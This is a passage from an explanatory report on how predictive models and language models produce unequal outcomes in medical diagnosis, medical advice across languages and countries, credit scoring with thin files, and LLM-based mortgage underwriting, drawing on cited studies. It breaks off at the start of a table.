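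The recorded severity of sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens at night, is a realistic example of such a label. Doctors often judge it by counting the pauses that also lower the oxygen reading. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports research from Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, in which this method identified roughly 20% fewer of the pauses detected by airflow in Black participants than in White ones. If a clinic requires 15 events an hour to diagnose moderate apnoea, a White patient with a count of 18 qualifies. A Black patient with the same airflow would have a count of about 14 and be recorded as having mild disease. A model trained on those diagnoses would learn to treat the lower severity as correct.

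Regulators have been slow to require better testing. In 2013, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended that manufacturers test pulse oximeters on at least 10 people, including at least two with dark skin. Sleep Review reports that only 25% of the FDA's clearance summaries since 2016 mention race, ethnicity or skin colour. The agency's January 2025 draft, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, recommends testing at least 150 people, with at least a quarter in each of three skin-tone groups, according to MedTech Dive, a trade publication.

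The draft is not binding, and the FDA has not put it into effect. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it is only a second-tier priority for the 12 months from October 2026. Even the final version might not solve the problem. Martin and colleagues calculate that the draft would accept a difference of 1.5 percentage points between light and dark skin, at the upper end of what they found in the five devices. The current international standard, which is under revision, requires only 10 test subjects and has no rule on skin tone. Compliance with it is not mandatory in Britain.

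### People whose outcomes nobody sees

A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, which *Fair-OBNC* (2024) calls the selective labels problem. Employers face it too, since they never see how rejected candidates would have performed.

Because refused applicants produce no repayment records, a lender's overestimates of risk last longer than its underestimates. A lender that loses £5,000 on a default and earns £500 on a repaid loan will refuse anyone whose risk is above about 9%. If its model estimates one group's risk at 6% when the true figure is 12%, the lender approves these applicants, sees the defaults and corrects the model. If the model instead estimates 12% for a group whose true risk is 6%, the lender refuses them all. It then has no repayment data with which to correct the estimate, so the next model repeats the error. The lender also misses out on profit,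 since 100 loans to this group would earn an average of £17,000.

Filling the gaps by counting every refused applicant as a default makes the problem worse. In the label-error formula, this sets the false-alarm rate among refused applicants to 100%, so the new model learns to repeat the old refusals. Leaving these applicants out of the training data avoids this error but assumes that accepted and refused people with the same recorded features are equally likely to default.

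That assumption can fail in either direction. If loan officers approved people from one group only when they seemed exceptionally reliable in person, those borrowers will have repaid unusually well, and a model trained on them may underestimate the risk of the group's other applicants. Past unequal treatment therefore does not always lower a group's later scores, although a lender that refuses the whole group cannot discover that it overestimated the group's risk. Apart from the problem of missing repayment outcomes, some credit scores are less precise because the applicant has little credit history.

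Missing outcomes are harder to spot in healthcare than in lending. A refused loan has no repayment record, so a developer can count the missing outcomes. When a doctor does not order a test, the patient's record often contains no diagnosis, and the model is trained to treat that patient as healthy. If low scores then lead doctors to order fewer tests, a larger share of sick patients goes undiagnosed. In the earlier example, if the share of sick patients in group B with a recorded diagnosis fell from 60% to 50%, the second patient's score would drop from 30% to 25% without any change in the patient's health.

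These loops follow from how the models learn, but their size in practice is uncertain. Obermeyer and colleagues studied one algorithm without following it through repeated training. A lender could measure its own loop by approving a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse. If their true risk were 12%, 100 such loans would lose an average of £16,000. Similarly, a hospital could test a random sample of low-scoring patients to learn how many illnesses its records had missed.

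## Medical advice that changes with language, country and patient identity

Two equally ill patients should get the same risk score, but they may need different advice because the best treatment also depends on what is available nearby, what national guidelines recommend and what the patient wants. Differences in care for such reasons are called warranted variation. Unwarranted variation has no medical or practical justification, as when a doctor assumes that patients of one race feel less pain. A language model can miss a difference that should change its advice or react to one that should not.

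### Why identical answers are not always right

Osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, is common and well studied, but countries assess it differently. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) compares the US guideline for finding people at high risk of a fracture with the one for German-speaking countries. The US guideline combines a bone density measurement with FRAX, a risk calculator that uses about 10 variables. The German-language guideline uses a tool that covers bone density, sex, age and about 50 other variables. A condition included only in the German-language tool could therefore raise a woman's estimated risk in Vienna but not in Boston.

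Experts in both places can read the same international research, but their guidelines can still differ. Bui and colleagues attribute such differences to social and economic conditions and to the preferences of the people who write the guidelines. When two guidelines disagree, a model that gives the same answer in English and German will contradict at least one of them.

Tests of medical models often ignore that the right answer can differ between countries. Developers usually translate the questions from one language and keep the original answers, so any different answer counts as an error. Bui and colleagues describe two tests that translated a Spanish medical licensing exam into other languages without asking doctors from other countries whether the answers still applied. They also cite an evaluation of a chatbot that answered Indian women's questions about sexual and reproductive health.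 Under the scoring rules of the HealthBench test, the chatbot lost marks for Indian dietary advice that did not match a list of fish sold in the United States, and for breastfeeding advice that left out US federal law.

Other differences between languages are harder to defend. In one study that Bui and colleagues cite, GPT-4o and Qwen3 rated depression as less severe when prompted in Chinese than in English. A local guideline could change how doctors treat depression, but the language of a prompt is a poor reason to change the severity rating.

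Language is also an unreliable guide to which country's rules apply. A question in Spanish may come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Mexico or a patient in Buenos Aires.

Professionals disagree about whether models should answer medical questions the same way in every language or adapt their answers to the culture of the language used. Bui and colleagues surveyed 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States on this question. At least 75% of the anthropologists in each country preferred adaptation. Among medical professionals, 65% in Germany, 53% in Spain and 43% in the United States preferred identical answers, and only the German result differed significantly from an even split. The question was crude because it did not separate medical content from how a model communicates it, and it tied both to language instead of location. Bui and colleagues found no study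 that tested which approach leads to better outcomes for users.

A reasonable compromise would be for a model to give the same medical facts in every language but follow the guidelines of the patient's country, whatever language the patient uses. To do this, it would need the patient's location and that country's guidelines.

### How well models follow other countries' guidelines

*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do when the prompt names the region. It used *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work for doctors that has US and international editions. An automated system searched 82 topics for real differences between the editions, such as a different diagnostic threshold or first-choice drug. The system turned each difference into a patient description with two sets of marking criteria,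 one American and one international, which produced 731 pairs.

Seven Google models wrote a plan for each version. One of the seven, Gemini 3.8 Flash, also graded all the plans, including its own. A plan passed if it matched the regional recommendation or offered an acceptable alternative. These are the average pass rates, some of them worked out from the changes that Bergamaschi and colleagues report:

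| What the model received | US cases | International cases | US lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient and region only | 69.2% | 58.1% | 11.1 |
| Also web search results | 68.8% | 62.3% | 6.5 |
| Also the right regional guideline | 82.4% | 77.0% | 5.4 |

Web search helped with the international cases but made almost no difference to the American ones, probably because the models already knew American practice better. Supplying the right regional guideline helped much more, raising the international pass rate by 18.9 points. When given the wrong region's guideline, every model scored lower than it had with no guideline. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that a single document often overrides what a model learned in training. A hospital can steer a model towards local practice by supplying the local guideline, but supplying the wrong one can do harm.

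In some international cases, the models used local terms but applied American criteria for diagnosis or treatment. They mentioned the National Health Service, Britain's 999 emergency number or Hartmann's solution, a fluid that doctors give by drip. A British doctor who checked only the vocabulary would miss the error.

About half of the US lead remained when the models were given the right guideline, so missing knowledge is unlikely to explain all of it. The international criteria may have been harder to meet, or the models may have kept reverting to American practice. The experiment did not distinguish between these explanations.

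The length of the guideline may also have mattered. On a separate set of 3,200 US cases, every model did better with a short extract than with the full text, which covers many kinds of patient at once. But choosing an extract requires some idea of the diagnosis. The strongest model picked the right guideline by title 97.3% of the time when the patient's condition was already known or suspected and the question was about treatment, but only 56.1% of the time when it had to work out what might be wrong.

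Guidelines also change over time. In another 630 scenarios based on recent updates to the US edition, the models often gave the outdated advice. Giving them web search raised their pass rate by 4.6 points, while giving them the updated guideline raised it by 15.0.

All seven models came from the smaller Gemini Flash and Flash Lite ranges, and Gemini models also wrote the scenarios and graded the answers. Doctors had checked the grader on other cases, but not on the regional ones. The international edition draws mainly on guidelines from wealthy countries, including the United States, so the results provide little evidence about places with fewer drugs and tests. The gap could be larger there, because practice differs more.

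Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) covered more countries in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*. They extracted 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines, drawn from nine countries and regions and two international organisations. For each recommendation, a language model wrote a conversation in which a clinician applied it. The researchers then cut the conversation just before the clinician did so and had eight models continue it.

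The best model, GPT-5, followed the recommendation 63.2% of the time, and the weakest did so 21.8% of the time. Scores were much higher, from 71.1% to 89.6%, when the models only had to recognise a recommendation in a complete conversation, so a model that can recognise a guideline may still fail to apply it.

The models were worst at naming the guideline that a recommendation came from. GPT-5 gave the right title 29.7% of the time and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, 13.2%. GPT-5 led in most regions, but Chinese models did better on guidelines from mainland China. This suggests that models have a home advantage, as the Gemini models did on American cases, although Tan, Dai and colleagues describe it only for naming Chinese guidelines, not for following them. All eight models date from August 2025 or earlier.

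### When language stands in for location

People who ask a chatbot about their symptoms may not say where they live. The chatbot then has to guess their location, ask for it or give advice that ignores it.

Wong (2026), in *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, tested whether a model's medical advice changes with language, using a single invented patient. The patient was 38 and had a two-week headache that painkillers did not relieve, with blurred vision, morning nausea and occasional spots in front of the eyes. These symptoms could come from a tension headache or from dangerous pressure inside the skull. Wong wrote the description in six languages and gave each version to Gemini 3.5 Flash 30 times. The model had to rate the severity out of 10 and choose between the emergency room, a doctor's appointment and self-care. Wong then repeated the test with an added sentence that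 placed the patient in the United States.

| Language | Average severity, no location | Emergency room, no location | Emergency room, US location |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.7 | 30.0% | 40.0% |
| Arabic | 8.0 | 30.0% | 90.0% |
| Chinese | 8.0 | 20.0% | 96.7% |
| Spanish | 7.8 | 13.3% | 70.0% |
| Hindi | 8.0 | 0% | 73.3% |
| Japanese | 8.0 | 0% | 46.7% |

When given no location, the model never sent the Hindi or Japanese speaker to the emergency room, although it rated their symptoms at least as severe as the English speaker's. Wong argues that the model infers a country from the language and applies that country's habits. In Japan, for example, patients usually go to a clinic first.

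Two further tests support this explanation. When Wong placed the English-speaking patient in Tokyo, the emergency rate fell from 30% to 6.7%, and in Mumbai it fell to zero. When the model translated the Japanese description into English before assessing it, the rate was 36.7%, close to the original English result, so the model had not lost the meaning of the Japanese text.

This explanation is probably incomplete. If language mattered only as a clue to location, stating the location should have brought all six languages to about the same rate. But the rates ranged from 40% in English to 96.7% in Chinese, a difference too large to be chance variation between runs. The model may have treated someone writing in Chinese from the United States as a visitor without a regular doctor, but Wong did not test this. Stating the location, Wong's main suggestion for developers, changed the advice a great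 deal but did not make it equal across languages.

The experiment used one model, one case and 30 runs per condition. At that sample size, an observed rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%, and an observed rate of 30% with a true rate of 17% to 48%. The rates for Spanish and Chinese are too uncertain to rank against the others. These ranges cover only run-to-run variation, not how results would differ in other cases, such as chest pain or a sick child. No doctor or independent native speaker checked the six descriptions.

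Wong also had no doctors' answers for comparison, so nobody can say which rate was right. Sending a patient in Tokyo to a clinic may be sensible if the clinic can arrange a scan quickly, but the same advice could be dangerous for a Japanese speaker in San Francisco who has to wait three weeks for an appointment. The model's written reasons never mentioned location, so a user could not notice the assumption. A system could avoid this assumption by requesting the patient's location.

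In the vaccine test by Waight and colleagues, by contrast, models usually gave the American schedule regardless of the question's language. Models may infer a country's general habits from its language more readily than its exact rules, but two tests with different models and questions are not enough to establish that.

### The same illness in a different patient

A paired test can also keep the language and location the same and change the description of the patient. *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), from the New York hospital group Mount Sinai, describes such a test by Mahmud Omar and colleagues there. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. Half the cases were real and half were synthetic, according to AIM Research's *Not All Patients Are Equal in the Eyes of AI*.

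The models recommended advanced scans, such as CT or MRI, more often for patients described as having a high income, and no further testing more often for those with a low income. Some also recommended mental health evaluations based on the patient's identity, without a medical reason. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (Tzortzatou Nanopoulou, 2026) reports that models suggested these evaluations six to seven times more often for some LGBTQIA+ groups, a difference that clinical guidelines did not support.

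An overlapping team found a smaller effect of the same kind in patients with digestive symptoms. In *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 100 cases, each in 34 versions, one with no social details and 33 with different identities. The models decided whether the bowel condition was functional (without visible disease), whether the patient needed more tests or an endoscopy, and whether to make a mental health referral.

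The clearest differences were in mental health referrals. Compared with the version without social details, the odds of a referral were 1.63 times as high for Black patients without housing, 1.50 times for Black transgender women and 1.49 times for patients with a low income. At an odds ratio of 1.5, a referral rate of 20% would rise to about 27%. ChatGPT-o1 wrote the cases and two specialists reviewed them, but the cases may not resemble real clinic patients.

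Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, tested three Chinese models (Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan). They varied the patient's sex, ethnicity, education, income and health insurance in 19 teaching cases, using two options for each. This gave 32 versions of each case, and each model answered every version 25 times.

The models recommended referral to another hospital more often for patients who were uninsured (by 4.5 percentage points), from an ethnic minority (1.1 points) or on a low income (0.8 points). The insurance gap appeared in 16 of the 19 cases, but most of it came from Qwen. Liu and colleagues suspect that these referrals amount to refusing treatment, because a Chinese hospital may want to avoid a patient who cannot pay. The gaps by ethnicity and income are small, and they were detectable only because each side of a comparison had 22,800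 answers.

Unlike the models in the Mount Sinai test, the three Chinese models did not recommend scans more often for richer patients. In 11 of the 19 cases, the patient's background changed how high the models ranked the diagnosis that experts considered most likely, but not in a consistent direction. The largest effect was in a patient with a panic attack, where the models put the right diagnosis in their top three 53.3% of the time when the patient had only a primary school education and 31.8% when the patient had been to university.

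None of these studies traced a difference to particular training texts. Obermeyer and colleagues could test the cause of a predictive model's bias by changing the label it predicted and retraining it. Researchers who test a commercial language model see only its answers, so these studies leave untested the common and plausible explanation that the models learned from unequal care and from prejudiced writing about it.

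### Separating bias from random variation

Race and sex appear to affect newer models less than early ones. A systematic review, *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, cites research in which GPT-3.5 predicted death for 56.5% of White patients and up to 62.3% of Black patients. In an early test of pain treatment, GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated groups differently by race and gender. But a later test of GPT-4 and Gemini, using 40 real cases, found that neither race nor sex affected pain ratings or opioid recommendations.

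Young and Matthews describe these two pain studies in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026). In November 2026, they tested 17 models on the same question. The models included recent open ones such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Beam, but only the smaller models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The researchers used six cases of their own and 50 that a clinician had written for an earlier study. Each case appeared with eight patient identities, combining four racial or ethnic groups with two sexes. Some prompts stated the patient's race and sex, while others suggested them through a name.

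They made 1,386 comparisons with a White man who had the same illness. That many comparisons will produce some apparent differences by chance, and none remained after they corrected for this. When they corrected only within each model and type of test, six differences remained. All six favoured Black patients, who received a higher pain rating or an opioid more often.

A lack of significant differences can mean that a study was too small, so Young and Matthews also calculated how large a difference their data could rule out. On the 50 clinician-written cases, they could rule out a gap of more than a quarter of a point on a 10-point pain scale in 237 of 238 comparisons. The results for opioids were less precise. In nine of 238 comparisons, they could not rule out a gap of more than 10 percentage points in how often the model offered an opioid.

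Young and Matthews cite a study of emergency care by human clinicians in which 45% of women received an opioid, compared with 56% of men with similar pain. A gap that large is unlikely in most of the model comparisons.

The same paper shows why some earlier findings may be exaggerated. Young and Matthews use the term "noise floor" for the rate at which a model changes its answer when given an identical prompt. One of their models, Gemma 3, changed its decision on strong opioids in 17.9% of pairs of identical prompts, and in 19.3% of pairs when the patient's stated identity also changed. Changing the identity therefore added only 1.4 percentage points, but a tester who reported only the 19.3% would seem to have found that it changed nearly a fifth of decisions.

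This matters because studies often report bias by counting how often an answer changes. In an earlier study by Young and Matthews, five commercial models changed their assessment of an emergency patient between 9.9% and 43.8% of the time when only the patient's gender changed. Another team they cite found noise floors from 2.5% to 23.7% in six models. Part of the gender result could therefore be noise, but the two ranges come from different tests, so subtracting one from the other would not reliably show how much.

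Random variation is less of a problem for studies that compare how often each group receives a recommendation, because it moves answers in both directions and tends to cancel out over thousands of cases. It is therefore a poor explanation for the insurance gap that Liu and colleagues found, or for the extra mental health referrals.

Young and Matthews asked only for short, fixed-format answers and did not analyse the models' written reasons. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that bias can appear in an explanation even when the final answer stays the same. For example, a model might add that a patient is unlikely to take medicine as instructed. A doctor who read this could treat the patient differently, and a test that recorded only the dose would not detect this bias.

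The choice of model made far more difference than the patient's identity. In the 50 clinician-written cases, one model recommended the high opioid dose for a White man in 6% of its answers and another in 93%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered an opioid 9 to 13 percentage points less often when it was set to reason before answering. A patient's treatment could therefore depend mostly on which product the hospital bought. If hospitals in poorer areas bought weaker products, groups could receive unequal care even if no single model treated them differently.

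The conflicting studies mostly tested different patient characteristics. Young and Matthews varied race and sex, while many of the clearest effects in the other tests came from housing, income, insurance or gender identity. Another emergency triage study, which Young and Matthews cite, found harmful changes in priority when patients had a psychiatric history, were homeless or used substances, but not when their race, language or insurance varied. Developers may have trained models to be careful about race and sex but paid less attention to social circumstances. This explanation is a guess, and the studies also differ in their models, cases and questions.

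### When a difference between patients is justified

A paired test detects a difference but does not show whether it is warranted. Some tests count every difference as bias, which makes sense only if the patient's background should not matter in the chosen cases. Liu and colleagues deliberately chose such cases, and they note that in real practice a patient's background can rightly change the list of likely diagnoses.

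One way to judge a difference in medical advice is to ask what the detail about the patient changes, such as the chance of a disease, the effect of a treatment or the patient's ability to follow a plan. Pregnancy can rule out a drug. A patient without a home may have nowhere to refrigerate a medicine, so a doctor would be right to choose one that doesn't need it. Giving this patient the standard prescription would be bad care, even though other patients get the same one.

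Models recommended scans more often for richer patients, which fails this test because income does not change what a scan would reveal in two people with the same symptoms. A patient with a low income may be unable to pay, but then the doctor should explain the cost and offer alternatives. If the model recommends no further tests, the doctor may never learn that a scan would have been useful.

Mental health referrals are harder to judge. If depression is more common among unemployed people, an unemployed patient is more likely to have it, but a doctor can learn much more by asking about mood and sleep than by relying on a group average. An extra question about mental health takes little time and may help, but a referral that replaces an investigation of the patient's stomach pain could delay the right diagnosis. Researchers would need to know whether these referrals came in addition to other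 care or instead of it.

A model that refers uninsured patients elsewhere may accurately reflect what some hospitals do and still be unfair. The referral may help a patient find care they can afford, but if the patient needs urgent treatment, it repeats a refusal that has no medical justification. Liu and colleagues counted the referrals but did not judge whether each one helped or harmed the patient.

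A difference can also be justified for one purpose but not another. A patient's low income is relevant when a doctor plans their care, but not when a model is only rating their pain. Hospitals could give a model such details only when the task requires them, although clues to them will often remain in the patient's notes.

### From simulated advice to real care

All the tests of language and identity described here used written cases, and none followed a patient who received the advice. A biased recommendation affects care only if a doctor or patient acts on it.

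Bergamaschi and colleagues give some idea of how doctors respond to AI advice. Nine primary care doctors wrote plans for 200 cases, then read an AI recommendation and could revise their plan. The share of plans that met the guideline rose from 50.5% to 70.0%, and only 3.0% of plans got worse. The doctors did not accept every suggestion, and one refused to start thyroid medicine before a test had confirmed the diagnosis.

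The doctors changed their plans most often in cases outside their usual work. They left 22.1% of plans unchanged in ordinary primary care cases but only 7.5% in specialist cases. If a model's advice were biased, doctors might be most likely to pass on the bias in the cases they know least about. The study did not test this, because it did not vary the patients' identity. It also had no group of doctors who revised their plans without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from reconsidering the case.

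Doctors could narrow or widen a gap in a model's advice. Suppose the model recommends referral for 14.5% of uninsured patients and 10% of insured ones, a gap of 4.5 percentage points. If doctors follow half the recommendations in both groups, the gap in actual referrals shrinks to 2.25 points. If they follow 80% for uninsured patients and 40% for insured ones, perhaps because the advice fits their expectations, the gap grows to 7.6 points.

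Better advice does not always lead to better health. Bergamaschi and colleagues cite a 2026 randomised trial in which an AI system in primary care improved the quality of treatment plans but did not significantly reduce the number of patients whose treatment had failed after 14 days. By the same reasoning, somewhat worse advice for one group may not always harm that group's health, but it could still waste its members' time or money, or reduce their trust.

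A similar trial could measure bias directly. Some clinics would use the model and others would not, and researchers would compare the difference in care between groups of patients:

effect on the gap = (gap in clinics with the model) − (gap in clinics without it)

A negative result would mean that the model had made care more equal. This is possible because doctors also treat some groups worse than others. Measuring a change in equality would require many more patients than measuring average quality, because each group is only part of the total. Mount Sinai announced in 2025 that the researchers planned to test models in hospitals, but there were no results from real patients in the announcement.

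People who ask a chatbot directly have no doctor to correct its advice. If a Hindi speaker in the United States reads a chatbot's answer and decides not to go to an emergency room, the hospital has no record of that decision. Researchers could study such decisions by asking users to share their conversations and tracking what they do next.

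## Credit decisions built on thin, noisy and national credit files

Lenders judge most applicants partly by a credit file, the record of past borrowing that a credit bureau compiles from lenders' reports. Someone who has borrowed little has a short or "thin" file, and someone who has just moved to a new country may have none. A thin file makes it harder for a lender to recognise a good borrower, even though it isn't evidence of a bad one.

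### From a credit file to a decision

A credit score is a predictive model's estimate of default risk, converted to a convenient scale. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, list five parts of the file that matter most: the number of accounts, the length of the history, past defaults, balances and use of available credit, and the mix of loan types. Developers design standard US scores to predict whether a borrower will fall three months behind within two years. If p is the estimated probability of default, the usual conversion has this form:

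score = a + b × ln((1 − p) / p)

The fraction is the odds of repayment, and a and b set the scale. If a score of 600 means odds of 30 to 1 and the odds double every 20 points, a score of 620 means odds of 60 to 1. Between those two scores, the risk of default falls from 3.2% to 1.6%.

A mortgage lender combines the applicant's credit score with other information, such as the size of the loan relative to the home's value and the applicant's debts relative to income. US credit scores leave out income, which lenders check separately.

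A short file gives a less certain score because careful and careless borrowers look alike at first. Suppose careful borrowers miss 1% of their monthly payments and careless ones miss 5%, and each month is independent. After a year, 89% of the careful borrowers and 54% of the careless ones have a clean record, so a clean record is only 1.6 times as common among the careful. After ten years, the figures are 30% and 0.21%, a ratio of about 140.

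### How noise leads to mistaken refusals

Two hypothetical groups of applicants have the same distribution of true creditworthiness, with a mean of 640 points and a standard deviation of 50. A lender wants to approve everyone whose true value is at least 660, but it sees only a score, which is the true value plus a random error. The errors average zero in both groups, but their standard deviation is 25 points in group A and 55 in group B.

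A careful lender does not take a noisy score at face value. Its best estimate lies between the score and the group's average:

estimate = average + w × (score − average)

w = (spread of true values)² / [(spread of true values)² + (spread of errors)²]

Here w is 0.80 for group A and 0.45 for group B. An applicant from group A who scores 680 has an estimate of 672, and the lender approves the loan. An applicant from group B with the same score has an estimate of 658, and the lender refuses.

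| Per 1,000 applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score needed for approval | 665 | 684 |
| Truly at or above 660 | 345 | 345 |
| Approved | 327 | 276 |
| Truly at or above 660 but refused | 76 | 154 |

Mistaken refusals double, although the groups are equally creditworthy and the scores are not biased against either. Mistaken approvals also rise from about 60 to about 85.

The lender could produce this result without knowing anyone's race. If it discounts scores from thin files and group B has more thin files, group B's members will lose more points. If the lender instead ignored the noise and required 665 from everyone, it would approve 368 people in every 1,000 from group B, but it would still wrongly refuse 112 and lend to about 135 who fall short.

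Noise can also raise a group's approval rate. If both groups averaged 680, above the cut-off, the careful lender would approve 67% of group A and 72% of group B, because it would pull bad scores up towards a good average. Even then, it would wrongly refuse more people from group B.

### Measuring the noise in American credit scores

Blattner and Nelson measured this kind of noise in the US mortgage market. They linked credit records of 50 million anonymised consumers from the bureau TransUnion, covering 2009 to 2017, to property deeds, a marketing dataset and public information about lenders. They estimated each person's minority status from name and address, treating all racial and ethnic minorities as one group. They studied VantageScore 3.0, a widely used commercial credit score.

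Lenders never see how refused applicants would have repaid, so the researchers measured risk using other kinds of credit, which more than 90% of applicants had. They checked who fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years. By this measure, the score's AUROC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

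They then built a mathematical model of a lender, like the example above, and fitted it to actual approvals, scores and defaults. To do this, they needed the default rate of borrowers who only just qualified. US regulators regularly examine how well banks serve poorer areas, and banks lend more in those areas shortly before an examination. If a bank makes 10 extra loans at that time and has 3 extra defaults, borrowers who only just qualify default about 30% of the time.

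The standard deviation of the noise in credit scores was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. Lenders approved about 35% of minority applicants and more than half of the others. In a simulation that made scores equally precise for both groups but left applicants' true risks unchanged, the approval gap shrank by up to half. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants came from correcting mistaken refusals.

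Unequal information can produce this gap even if lenders apply the same standard to everyone. Among borrowers who only just qualified, 6.9% of minority borrowers and 6.3% of others defaulted, so Blattner and Nelson found no sign that banks demanded lower risk from minority applicants. Much of the remaining gap probably reflects the higher average default risk they estimated for minority applicants, which may itself result from past inequality.

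The figure of 2.2 depends on assumptions, for example that the errors follow a bell curve. The AUROC comparison does not need those assumptions and shows a gap in the same direction, so the gap's existence is more certain than its size. The estimates for borrowers at the margin come from people refinancing homes in poorer areas and may not hold for first-time buyers.

### Why a better algorithm does little for a thin file

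A credit score may be less accurate for minority applicants because the training data included too few of them, or because one formula covers groups that need different ones. Blattner and Nelson tested both explanations by training their own models on 364,979 mortgage applicants, with up to 219 facts from each credit file. They trained a separate model for each group, and they also gave the groups equal weight. Neither change affected the accuracy gap much. Adding more people with thin files to the training data does not add information to any one person's file.

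Differences in the credit files themselves explained much more of the gap in AUROC, between 46% and 53%. The score's AUROC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority consumers were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Scores were also less accurate for people who had seriously defaulted before, and minority applicants were overrepresented in that group too.

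Most of the remaining gap was among people with no recorded default. One possible reason is that their missed payments never reached the main bureaus, for example because they borrowed from payday lenders, which offer small short-term loans. Adding payday loan records to the models did not shrink the gap, however. Another possibility is that minority and low-income workers have less stable incomes, which makes a first default harder to predict from any credit file. If so, collecting more borrowing records could never make the scores equally precise, and the simulation's result is a best case.

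Thin files can also perpetuate themselves, because a person who is refused a loan does not gain an account that would have made their next credit score more certain.

Machine learning may improve predictions overall and still leave some groups worse off. Blattner and Nelson cite research by Fuster and colleagues, who warn that more flexible models can reduce approval rates for disadvantaged groups. Suppose, for example, that a lender refuses anyone with a default risk above 9%. An old model gives 100 applicants from one group a risk of 8% each, so the lender approves them all. A better model gives 40 of them a risk of 2% and the other 60 a risk of 12%, so the lender now approves only 40. In another group, the old model gave all 100 applicants a risk of 10%, and the lender refused them. If the better model gives half of them a risk of 4% and half a risk of 16%, 50 people gain a loan.

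The new model is more accurate for both groups, and the lender avoids loans that would lose money. The 60 people who lose access to credit were riskier than the old model estimated, so refusing them is not the kind of mistake that noise causes. Blattner and Nelson found that changing the model had a small effect compared with the differences between files.

### Borrowers who move country

Migrants are the extreme case of the thin-file problem. A person who has repaid loans for 15 years in one country may appear to have no credit history when they apply to a lender in another.

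One obstacle to using a newcomer's foreign credit records is matching them to the person. TransUnion linked the data in Blattner and Nelson's study by social security number, name and latest address. Records of a newcomer's old loans have no US social security number, list a foreign address, and may have the name in another alphabet. Even if a US bureau could match the records, the foreign lenders or their bureau would have to supply them, and limits on exporting personal data, such as China's, might prevent that.

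The same credit record can also mean different things in different countries. If one country's bureau records every payment and another's records only missed ones, an empty file in the second country could belong to someone who has never missed a payment or to someone who has never borrowed. A lender also can't read a foreign score of 700 on its own scale, because the developers fitted that score to a population with a different base rate of default. To convert the score reliably, the lender would need to know how earlier migrants with known foreign scores had repaid, and it won't collect much of that evidence if it refuses most migrants who apply.

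Without a usable history, the lender has to rely on local facts, such as the applicant's current income and deposit. In the formula above, a score that carries no information has a weight of zero, so the estimate is the average for similar applicants. Every newcomer with the same income and deposit gets the same assessment, however well they repaid in their home country. If that average is just below the cut-off, the lender refuses all of them.

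Rent payments and bank transactions could fill part of the gap, since they start to build up in a person's first months in a country. The payday loan test gives only a weak reason for caution about such alternative data. Blattner and Nelson cite research showing that people who take payday loans are often behind on ordinary loans too, so payday loan records may repeat what the file already contains. Rent and wages are a different kind of information. But bank transactions could also introduce new proxies, since regular transfers to relatives abroad may reveal national origin, a protected attribute in US credit law.

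Blattner and Nelson did not study migrants separately, but their results make it likely that newcomers with thin files receive noisier scores. We can only guess how much an imported credit file or a record of rent payments would help.

### Language models as mortgage underwriters

A language model can assess a loan application without a credit score, but it may react to details unrelated to the applicant. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hidden in the Reasons* with 8,373 real US mortgage applications from 2023. Lenders had refused all of them, and all came from areas in five states with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents.

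The researchers made two versions of each application, with the same applicant income, loan amount, debt-to-income ratio and loan-to-value ratio. One version gave the real neighbourhood's average income and percentage of minority residents. The other gave these figures for a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar average income. Four small open models judged both versions under four sets of instructions, for a total of 267,936 evaluations.

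With no instruction about bias, three of the four models rejected applications clearly more often when the neighbourhood was a minority area. The widest gap was for Hispanic areas in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B rejected 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the same applications when the neighbourhood was changed to a White one. As in the medical tests, random changes in the answers would largely cancel out over many pairs.

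The fourth model, Mistral-7B, showed almost no gap in its refusals but a large gap in the reasons it gave for them. Agarwal and colleagues had the models choose from the standard list of reasons that lenders in the United States use to report refusals, and compared the reasons only where a model had refused both versions. For Hispanic areas in New York, Mistral-7B gave an average of 3.47 reasons for refusing the minority-area version and 2.56 for the White-area version. It gave "other" as a reason in 51.3% of the minority-area refusals and 7.7% of the White-area ones.

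Some of the models' reasons had no basis in the application. Credit history appeared more often among the reasons from Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a model adapted for finance, for minority areas in 7 of 15 combinations of state and group, although the prompt contained no credit history. Inadequate collateral appeared more often among Llama-3.1-8B's reasons for minority areas in 13 of 15, although the loan was the same share of the home's value in both versions.

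These errors matter because refused applicants use the reasons to decide what to fix. An applicant who is told "insufficient cash" can save a larger deposit, but one who is told "other" has nothing to correct or dispute. Most of the reasons the models added for minority areas were not ones the real lenders had given for the same applications.

Telling a model to be fair had mixed results. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, each model refused the minority-area version, averaged over the 15 combinations:

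| Model | No instruction | Told to ignore the neighbourhood | Told to act as a fair-lending examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
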